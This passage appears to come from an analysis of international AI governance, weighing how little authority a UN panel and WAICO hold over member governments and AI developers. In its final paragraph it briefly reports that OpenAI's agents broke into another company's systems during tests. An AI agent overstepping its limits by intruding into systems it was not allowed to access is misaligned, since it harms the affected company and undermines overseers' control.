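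There is little danger of either body escaping its members' control. If the panel exaggerated a risk, governments could decline to renew its mandate. WAICO's Secretariat can only carry out the Council's decisions, and it has nothing that members depend on. These limits probably made governments more willing to accept such thin rules, including the lack of any stated power to dismiss panel members.

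Those gaps would become serious if either body gained real authority. Magliveras imagines WAICO adopting binding principles on AI without a new treaty. If the Council could do that by a two-thirds vote, 18 governments at a poorly attended meeting could bind all 38. The Secretariat would then interpret the principles, and the members would have no clear way to dismiss its head.

The lack of power also limits what the two bodies can do about dangerous AI. The UN panel could have told governments that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests. WAICO has even less influence over OpenAI because the United States is not a member. WAICO's founders have also promised not to restrict members' AI unnecessarily.
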